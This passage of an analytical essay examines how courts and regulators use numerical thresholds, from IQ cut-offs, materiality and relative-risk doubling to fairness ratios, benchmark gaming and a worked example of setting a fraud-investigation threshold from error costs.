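A month later, the Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. The denial sets no precedent, but *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reported that Texas is likely to execute him, even though experts for both the state and the defense had found him ineligible.

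### Ten patients and a cold remedy

The Court has also refused to treat statistical significance as a decisive cut-off. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a zinc-based cold remedy that brought in about 70 percent of the company's sales. Doctors warned Matrixx about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and by September 2003 one doctor had seen ten such patients. The company did not disclose these reports, and the next month it told investors that Zicam was "poised for growth".

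Investors sued Matrixx for fraud and had to show that the missing information was material, meaning a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant number of cases.

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance the test for materiality, which it held "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule". Statistical significance still matters, but it is "not dispositive in every case", according to the opinion as quoted in *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality*. The source, content and context of the reports matter too. Justice Sotomayor's opinion also noted that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. But drug companies need not disclose every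 report of harm, she wrote, as quoted in Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Limited adverse event reports can be relevant to investors says Supreme Court*.

The Court's conclusion makes statistical sense. Ten patients at one clinic can't show how often Zicam users lose their sense of smell compared with other people, so a significance test may not be possible. Such a test also accounts only for chance, while an investor cares about the size of the possible loss. If the reports created a 10 percent chance that Zicam would have to leave the market, the expected loss would be about 7 percent of the company's sales. When news broke in January 2004 that regulators were looking into complaints, the share price fell about 12 percent, from $13.55 to $11.97.

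### The 5 percent rule of thumb

Many companies and auditors used 5 percent as a cut-off for materiality, assuming that a smaller error in a financial statement did not matter. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, responded in August 1999 with Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99.

The staff did not object to using 5 percent as a first step. A company could make a preliminary assumption that a smaller error was immaterial, but the percentage was "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality". The company also had to consider whether the error turned a loss into a profit, hid a failure to meet analysts' expectations, raised managers' pay or concealed an illegal transaction.

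Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million, and it earns $98 million but reports $101 million. The error is only about 3 percent of profit, but it makes the company appear to have beaten expectations when it fell short. The 5 percent rule compares the error with profit, while investors may care more about how far profit was from what they expected.

The bulletin does not bind courts, but the federal appeals court in New York has found it persuasive. In *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000), the appeals court revived a case that a lower court had dismissed because the disputed income was only 1.7 percent of the company's revenue. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), the same court called 5 percent a good starting place. The alleged error involved about 0.3 percent of the bank's assets, and the court found it immaterial after also considering the other factors.

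### A drug dog's record

The Supreme Court's main decision on drug-detection dogs concerned a fixed list of evidence rather than a numerical cut-off. In 2006, a dog named Aldo signaled that he smelled drugs at the door of Clayton Harris's truck in Florida. The officer searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo had been trained to detect, but found ingredients for methamphetamine. The search was legal only if the officer had probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find contraband or evidence of a crime.

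Florida's highest court held that to show a dog is reliable, the state must always produce several kinds of records, including records of how often the dog had alerted in the field and officers had found nothing. The officer who handled Aldo, the dog in the case, had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

In *Florida v. Harris*, Justice Kagan (2013) wrote for a unanimous Court that rejected the checklist. She wrote that probable cause depends on all the circumstances and that one missing record should not defeat strong evidence of other kinds. She added that a court can presume a dog's alert provides probable cause if a genuine organization has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently completed a suitable training program. The defendant can then challenge the training, the test or the particular alert.

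Kagan preferred controlled tests because field records can be wrong about both misses and false alerts. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the officer usually doesn't search, so nobody discovers the mistake. If a dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were well hidden or no longer there. In a controlled test, the examiners know where the drugs are.

This is a good argument about how well a dog can smell, but probable cause concerns what a search is likely to find. A dog can correctly detect a lingering odor in a car that no longer contains drugs. As with the melanoma detector, the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the target is. If 1 car in 50 contains drugs, and a dog alerts to 95 percent of cars with drugs and 5 percent of cars without them, only about 28 percent of its alerts are correct. A controlled test can't measure this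 percentage, because the examiners choose how many cars contain drugs. Field records, despite their faults, give a better estimate.

The Court has repeatedly refused to say what probability amounts to probable cause, so a judge would have no numerical cut-off to compare even perfect records with.

### Doubling the risk

Some courts use a numerical cut-off in lawsuits over drugs and toxic substances. A plaintiff must usually prove that the substance "more likely than not" caused the illness. The main evidence is often a study that gives a relative risk, which is the rate of the illness among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people.

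Suppose 100 in 10,000 unexposed people develop a cancer. With a relative risk of r, the number among 10,000 exposed people is 100r, of which 100(r − 1) are extra cases. The share of cases attributable to the exposure is therefore

(r − 1) / r.

A relative risk of 1.8 means that 180 cases occur among exposed people for every 100 expected without the exposure. The extra 80 cases are 44 percent of the total. This share rises to 50 percent at a relative risk of 2 and 67 percent at 3. If the share is also the probability that the exposure caused a particular plaintiff's cancer, the "more likely than not" standard requires a relative risk above 2.

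The federal appeals court in California adopted this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. It required the plaintiffs' statistical evidence to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. But the court added in a footnote that a plaintiff could combine a lower relative risk with other evidence, such as evidence ruling out other causes.

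The Texas Supreme Court was stricter. In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case, it required plaintiffs who rely on epidemiological studies to show more than a doubling of risk, though it said this was not a "litmus test". A relative risk above 2 would not be enough if the study was badly designed or its result could easily be due to chance. In *Merck v. Garza* (2011), about the painkiller Vioxx, the court confirmed that a statistically significant doubling was a minimum requirement.

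New Jersey's supreme court was more flexible in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer. It treated a relative risk of 2 as "one piece of evidence, among others", and allowed an expert to consider the patient's own exposure, family history and diet.

The cut-off is harsh when courts apply it to everyone in a group. At a relative risk of 1.8, all 180 people with cancer would lose, although the exposure caused at least 80 of the cases. At 2.2, all 220 would win, although 100 people would have developed cancer anyway. This small change in the estimate would reverse every verdict, even if the study isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.8 from 2.2.

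### Extra cases and earlier cases

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the attributable share need not equal the probability of causation. The formula counts only extra cases, but an exposure can also bring on earlier an illness that would have occurred anyway. The law generally treats hastening an injury as causing it, though the damages may be smaller.

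Suppose a study follows the 10,000 exposed people to age 70 and finds 180 cancers, where 100 were expected without exposure. If the exposure also brought on 30 of those 100 cancers several years early, it played a part in 110 of the 180 cases, or 61 percent, although the formula still gives 44 percent. If it hastened every cancer, the share would be 100 percent. A count of cases by age 70 can't distinguish these possibilities.

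In this example, the formula gives only a minimum. A relative risk below 2 may mean that the study alone does not prove the plaintiff's case, but it doesn't prove that the exposure was probably harmless. The *Daubert* court overlooked this when it said that a relative risk below 2 "tends to disprove" causation. The mistake mattered less for Bendectin than it would have for cancer, because a drug can make a tumor appear earlier but can't do the same with a birth defect.

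The 2011 edition of the federal courts' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* made this distinction. It listed the absence of acceleration as one of the formula's assumptions, and said that researchers usually can't tell acceleration from new disease in studies of chronic adult illnesses. Few courts have addressed the objection mathematically. Courts have more often limited the test for other reasons.

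In litigation over radiation from the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, a trial judge required plaintiffs to show a dose large enough to double their risk. In 2002 the appeals court that had decided *Daubert* reversed that ruling. It reasoned that scientists already knew radiation could cause cancer, whereas no one had established that Bendectin, the drug at issue in *Daubert*, could cause birth defects.

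The UK Supreme Court refused to require a doubling of risk in *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011). Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Her exposure at work had raised her risk by 18 percent, so about 15 percent of her total risk was attributable to it. Her family still won, because a special rule in English law requires mesothelioma claimants to prove only a material increase in risk.

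Congress used the 50 percent cut-off differently in a compensation program for nuclear weapons workers that it created in 2000. Officials estimate the probability that radiation caused a worker's cancer, then compare the upper end of a 99 percent range, rather than the best estimate, with the cut-off. The cut-off is still decisive, but the uncertainty favors the worker, who can qualify with a best estimate of 20 percent if the range extends to 50.

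### One in a thousand

The Supreme Court suggested a number of its own in a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency assumed that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe and did not estimate how many workers the lower limit would protect.

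The Court struck down the new limit. Four justices, led by John Paul Stevens, said that OSHA must first find that a workplace poses a "significant" risk. They said that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapors significant. They added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability.

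The two examples are a factor of a million apart, and the justices did not say where between them the line should fall. They also did not say over what period the second risk, one in a thousand, should be measured. A risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to about 4.4 percent over a 45-year working life. OSHA chose one in a thousand over a working life as its guide, which is much stricter for employers than one in a thousand per year.

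When OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, it estimated that exposure throughout a working life would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and 10 at the new one. OSHA uses a risk of 1 in 1,000 to help determine when it may act, not to define a safe level. The remaining risk was still ten times that figure, but the law also requires limits to be feasible.

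### Where the pattern fails

In most of these cases, a number could start an inquiry or shift the burden of proof but not settle the matter. Courts have treated consumer surveys and statistics on hiring and AI copying in much the same way. Measurement error is a better explanation for judges' resistance to conclusive numbers than whether someone's life or liberty is at stake.

The Supreme Court has set conclusive cut-offs in criminal cases when the quantity was easy to measure. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it banned the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, while accepting that some younger people are more mature than some adults. In *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), it ruled that once a suspect has asked for a lawyer, police can't try to question him again until he has been out of custody for 14 days. Age is an imperfect proxy for maturity, as time out of custody is for freedom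 from pressure, but both can be measured with little room for dispute. An IQ score is also an imperfect proxy, and its measurement is uncertain.

Flexible tests don't always protect the person whose liberty is at stake. In *Hall*, flexibility gave a prisoner another chance to avoid execution. In *Harris*, it gave drivers less protection than the rigid checklist would have, because it made a search easier for the police to justify.

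The Texas rule on doubling of risk is strict even though relative risks are uncertain and only money is at stake. Requiring statistical significance accounts for some of that uncertainty, but only in the defendant's favor. The rule makes no similar allowance for a plaintiff whose estimated relative risk is 1.8 with a confidence interval that extends well above 2.

*Beating the Odds*, a note in the *Minnesota Law Review*, contrasts *Matrixx* with the criminal case against Scott Harkonen, a drug company's chief executive. Harkonen had announced that a trial showed his company's drug helped patients with a lung disease live longer. The trial's planned analysis had not reached statistical significance, and the most impressive result came from a group of patients that the company selected after seeing the data. A jury convicted him of fraud, though President Trump later pardoned him. The note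 describes the government's reliance on statistical significance as seemingly the opposite of the Court's reasoning in *Matrixx*. But the jury also had to find that Harkonen intended to deceive, and the missing significance was only part of the evidence, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to.

Drunk-driving law is a harder exception to explain, because California's courts accept a conclusive alcohol limit even though a conviction can mean jail. California's legislature was free to make the reading itself the offense. Florida couldn't do the same in *Hall*, because the Constitution protects people with intellectual disabilities and a state can't remove that protection by defining the disability as a test score.

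## What does a number leave out, and how can a threshold be defended?

Florida's IQ cut-off failed partly because a test score can't show how a person copes with everyday life. Every number that stands for a legal standard leaves something out. How much this matters depends largely on whether people use the number to prompt further inquiry or to settle the question.

### Reasons and intent

The law often lets people justify conduct that looks bad statistically. In the European Union, a neutral rule that mostly disadvantages one sex or ethnic group is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) describes a Swedish case about an employer that required applicants to know Swedish. The labor court accepted that this could disadvantage anyone who wasn't Swedish, but ruled for the employer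 because the job justified the requirement. The requirement would have produced the same gap in hiring rates even if the job had not needed Swedish.

A ratio can still be used for the first step, which is to show a disadvantage. Once a worker has shown enough of one, European courts, like American ones, require the employer to justify it. That justification is left out only if the assessment stops at the ratio, as it does in software that treats any ratio below 0.8 as discrimination.

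Intent is harder to recover from a number, because a count of false statements can't show which speakers knew their statements were false. This is a serious objection to any automated finding of fraud, but it matters little where the law doesn't require intent, as with disparate impact, misleading advertising and the alcohol limit for drivers.

### Context

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU discrimination law depends on context by design, an approach they call "contextual equality". Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, which population the figures should cover and how large a gap is too large. For example, figures on part-time workers in Berlin didn't count as evidence against a rule that applied to all of Germany, but a court did accept Bavarian figures against a rule for Bavarian civil servants.

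The Court of Justice usually describes an unlawful gap in phrases such as "considerably more" women than men. In the few cases with percentages, it found apparent discrimination where women made up 80, 87, 87.9 or 89 percent of the people affected. One of the Court's advisers thought 60 percent would probably be too low. Nobody has said where the threshold lies between 60 and 80 percent, and a smaller gap may be enough if it has lasted for years. A developer who set the threshold at 80 percent in a program would be inventing a rule that the Court has avoided making.

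Flexibility also has drawbacks, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. Courts have used contradictory tests, protection varies between countries, and a company can pick whichever fairness metric makes its system look best. They therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people rejected, after accounting for a legitimate factor that affects both.

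Their example is a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the overall figures seemed to show bias against women because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. After adjusting for department, women were 42 percent of those admitted and 40 percent of those rejected, a slight difference in their favor. The statistic has no threshold, so a court would still have to decide whether a gap was too large. It would also have to decide whether the adjustment was fair. If a university had steered women away from some departments, adjusting for department would hide that discrimination.

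Wachter and colleagues are right that software can't reach the verdict, but their proposal shows that it can supply much of the evidence. Which statistic to use remains a legal question. A later paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, offers a checklist for choosing a fairness metric under EU law.

Evaluators can also recover some context by setting a separate threshold for each kind of case. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers and pass on the comparisons they are unsure about. With 48 labeled examples for setting it, a single confidence cut-off for two kinds of task had a 39.7 percent chance of lowering accuracy by more than two percentage points. Separate cut-offs reduced that chance to 11.8 percent. Separate thresholds can account only for differences that someone has anticipated.

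### The individual case

In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against a lender that had refused a man credit based on a statistical score. The score used his sex, first language, age and home district. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tribunal objected to the use of protected traits and also found data about other people inadequate for judging whether this man would repay a loan.

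Orwat and colleagues extend the point to fundamental rights in general. A regulator that accepts a 2 percent error rate may be certifying a system that violates the rights of 2 people in every 100. A right is supposed to protect each person, and exceptions need a specific justification. They add that some harms, such as an affront to human dignity, can't be measured, and that regulators may ignore whatever they can't measure.

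Human officials make mistakes too, and leaving their error rate unmeasured doesn't lower it. That is a good reason to measure errors and to prefer the process that makes fewer of them. But a person wronged by the better process still needs a way to get the decision changed.

### The chance to contest

People can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Wachter and colleagues point out that a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her résumé, or how it treated other applicants. Even if she finds out, she may not be able to afford experts. An adviser to the Court of Justice warned that requiring statistics could lead to a "battle of numbers", which would favor the side with the more convincing statistics.

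Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, often with no human involvement. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits, and some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the system's findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong.

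A number can also make a decision easier to challenge. Someone who knows her score, the cut-off and the facts behind both can dispute more than someone told only that an official was unconvinced. But she also needs time to respond and an official with the power to overrule the score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that one reason to require an AI system to perform better than the procedure it replaces may be that people can't easily contest its decisions.

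### Who makes the value judgment

A technical standard is an agreement among experts and interested groups on how to do something. In other industries, a test usually checks whether a product meets an existing standard. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that in AI the tests come first and then take the place of the missing agreement. In its account, authority passes from specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection to AI experts, many of whom work for the companies that sell the models.

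Orwat and colleagues make a similar argument about fairness metrics. Each metric is based on a particular idea of justice, so a regulator that adopts one metric for every use of AI chooses that idea for the whole of society. People may not notice this choice because a formula looks neutral.

Vague laws also leave value judgments to someone, possibly an unelected judge. The AI Act, by design, lets providers propose what "appropriate" accuracy means. Engineers know things legislators don't, such as which errors a test can detect. None of this justifies letting a company decide alone how much harm other people should bear.

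Abdu and Jacobs say that the lack of agreed tests lets companies choose evaluations strategically, but they give no example. xAI's former 50 percent limit on dishonesty does fit their description of authority, since the company chose both the test and the limit. Abdu and Jacobs want the goals agreed before anyone designs the test, and they want experts in the relevant harm and the people affected to have a role. They accept that this would not fully solve the problem, because large companies have also dominated ordinary standards bodies.

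This is the most serious loss. Giving the number a modest legal role can leave room for explanations, context and appeals, but even a number that only triggers a review determines whom officials look at and whom they ignore.

### The case for numbers

Human judgment can be inconsistent. In a 1974 study, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 federal judges to propose sentences based on the same case files. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. A 2007 study of American asylum decisions found that one Miami immigration judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 percent.

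Formulas also tend to predict at least as well as experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, although the experts did better in a minority of studies.

A published threshold also lets people know the limit before they act. A driver can look up the alcohol limit before going out, and a developer can test a model before releasing it. Outsiders can use the number to check whether an agency followed its own rule. Despite their criticism, Orwat and colleagues accept that numbers make certification, monitoring and comparison easier. In legal work, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) quotes advice that lawyers should ask whether an AI tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. Without a number, they would have to rely on the vendor's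 assurances.

But consistency is valuable only if the rule is reasonably good. Michigan's computer applied the same rules to everyone and repeated the same mistakes thousands of times, which did more damage than a single bad caseworker could have done.

### What people do once a number counts

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the maxim that a statistic becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to meet a target for it. They can meet the target by stopping just short of a limit, tuning a product to the test, or changing the records.

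In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that reached certain levels of both computing performance and data transfer speed. The limit on transfer speed was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance as its restricted A100 but a transfer speed of 400 gigabytes a second. This was legal, and it showed that the rule exempted a powerful chip if it fell below the less important of the two limits. A year later the government dropped the condition on transfer speed.

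Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that could detect an official emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some American models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

AI companies can do something similar without breaking any law. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta had entered an experimental version optimized for conversation. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

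English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. The researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

A driver who has one drink fewer to stay below the legal limit is also safer, so changing behavior to meet a threshold is not always gaming. It is a problem when the number improves but the thing it stands for does not. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the official score with a second measure that carries no reward, as researchers did when they measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road. A cluster of results just inside the limit is another warning sign.

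### Setting the threshold: a worked case

Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year and may investigate a claimant for fraud if it has "reasonable suspicion". Its model estimates the probability that each claim is fraudulent, and the agency wants to turn the legal standard into a threshold for that probability. All figures in this example are invented.

The agency first writes down what the score can legally be used for. It can open an investigation because of a high score, but it can't stop payments on that basis or treat the score as proof of fraud. The investigator must still consider whether the claimant made an honest mistake, and the claimant gets to see the evidence and answer it. Michigan instead treated its computer's output as a finding of fraud.

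Next, the agency chooses a baseline. Its caseworkers pick 2,500 claims a year to investigate and find fraud in 15 percent of them, so the model should beat that percentage with the same number of investigations. In a copyright test, the baseline would be similar text that the model had never seen.

The agency then audits a random sample of 5,000 claims to estimate the error rates, because past investigations reveal fraud only where officials looked. It finds fraud in 100 claims, or 2 percent. Only 25 of the sampled claims have a score above 80 percent, and 22 of those are fraudulent. That is 88 percent, but with so few claims the true rate could be from about 69 to 97 percent. The agency therefore audits 300 high-scoring claims and again finds fraud in 88 percent, which narrows the range to roughly 84 to 92 percent. It also checks how often the model wrongly flags honest people in different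 groups.

The cut-off comes from the costs of the two errors. The agency values a needless investigation at $500, including the burden on the claimant, and a missed fraud at $4,500. Under the error-cost rule, it should investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds 500/(500 + 4,500), or 10 percent. If it valued a needless investigation at $2,000, the cut-off would be about 31 percent. The legislature, or the agency after a public consultation, should choose these values, not the company that sells the model.

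*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) follows this approach in deciding whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order or depart from it. The paper derives the cut-off from how bad one mistake is compared with the other. It specifies seven ratios for this comparison in advance, which give cut-offs from 10 to 91 percent. The main results use a ratio that gives a cut-off of 67 percent.

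### Leaving room for judgment

A single cut-off treats a claim at 11 percent like one at 95. The agency can instead have a caseworker read the file when the model is unsure. Let c be the cost of reading a file, and assume for now that the caseworker always reaches the right answer. Paying a claim without review is the cheapest choice when

p < c / C_FN,

and opening an investigation without review is cheapest when

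p > 1 − c / C_FP.

If reading a file costs $100, the two limits are 2.2 and 80 percent.

| Model's estimate | Claims | Fraudulent claims | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2% | 90,000 | 450 | Agency pays, apart from random audits |
| 2.2% to 10% | 7,500 | 330 | Caseworker reads the file |
| 10% to 80% | 2,000 | 780 | Caseworker reads the file |
| Above 80% | 500 | 440 | Agency opens an investigation |

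With a single cut-off at 10 percent, the agency would investigate 2,500 claimants. It would find fraud in 1,220 cases, far more than its caseworkers find now, but it would also investigate 1,280 honest claimants and miss 780 frauds. The errors would cost about $4.15 million. With the middle band, it would investigate only 60 honest claimants and miss 450 frauds. The total cost would be about $3 million, including $950,000 for reading files.

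Real caseworkers make mistakes. If they misjudge 10 percent of the files, the cost rises to about $3.9 million, and the number of honest people investigated rises to about 900. If they misjudge more than about one in eight, the band costs more than the single cut-off. An agency that adds human review therefore has to measure the reviewers' accuracy too, for example by giving some files to two people independently.

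*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tested a similar division of labor in content moderation, where a model applied the rules of 270 online communities. The system enforced decisions automatically only in communities where the model met two quality thresholds, and it sent all other decisions to people. It automated 78.6 percent of decisions, and 2.72 percent of those had no defensible basis in the rules, compared with 5.66 percent without the restriction. Raising one threshold from 85 to 90 percent made no difference, because the other already excluded the communities that the change would have removed, but a reader who saw only the stricter figure might have thought the system had become safer.

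Laboratories and factories have long used a simpler kind of margin. A laboratory that reports whether a product passes needs a "decision rule", which sets out how the result takes measurement uncertainty into account (*Decision Rule Guidance*, 2024, quoting an international standard). *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, explains why a pass mark alone isn't enough. A common solution is a guard band, a gap between the legal limit and the reading at which the tester acts. England's legal limit for drivers has long been 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 milliliters of breath, but under a long-standing policy the authorities have not prosecuted below 40.

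The English margin protects the driver. A factory that tests brakes would put the margin on the other side, rejecting some good brakes to avoid selling a bad one. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) explains that the choice of limit balances the consumer's risk of getting a defective product against the producer's risk of rejecting a sound one. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) treats guard bands as rough versions of the error-cost rule. In the benefits case, the evidence supports the upper limit of 80 percent by a small margin, since the low end of the audited range is 84.

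The same idea has begun to appear in AI testing. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) sets conditions for deploying a system underground, one of which limits how often the system may name a category that is absent from a later round of measurements. Random guessing would do so 55.8 percent of the time, and the paper sets the ceiling at half that, 27.9 percent. The system passes only if nearly all of its repeated runs stay below the ceiling. Readers can check this rule exactly, but the choice of half the random-guessing rate is a convention and isn't based on a calculation of harm.

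### Reasons, review and the missing steps

The agency then explains its choice by publishing the number's legal role, the baseline, the error rates with their uncertainty, the weights given to the two kinds of error, and who chose those weights. A threshold sweep would show how the results change at other thresholds. The agency may have to withhold some details of the model from the public, since fraudsters could tailor their claims to them, but a person under investigation still needs to know the facts held against her.

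Finally, the agency sets a review date, perhaps a year away, and keeps auditing 1,000 random claims below the lower limit. Without those audits, it would never find out about new kinds of fraud that the model misses. If fraud among those claims rose from 0.5 to 2 percent, the agency would have reason to bring the review forward. If it changes the threshold at the review, it should publish results under both the old and the new one.

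Developers of AI systems often measure error rates but usually omit the costs of those errors. Even papers that provide a formula for the threshold tend to leave the costs to the user. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows that the best threshold for a robot can mean anything from accepting every prediction to referring a large share of them elsewhere, depending on how the cost of an error compares with the cost of a referral. The practitioner must supply both costs. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise haven't published the cost ratio behind their precautionary safeguards.

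Uncertainty is the next most common omission. Few of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed dealt with it. A developer that doesn't know its margin of error can't tell which cases belong in the middle band. Fixed review dates are also rare, although California's compute threshold has a yearly review date.
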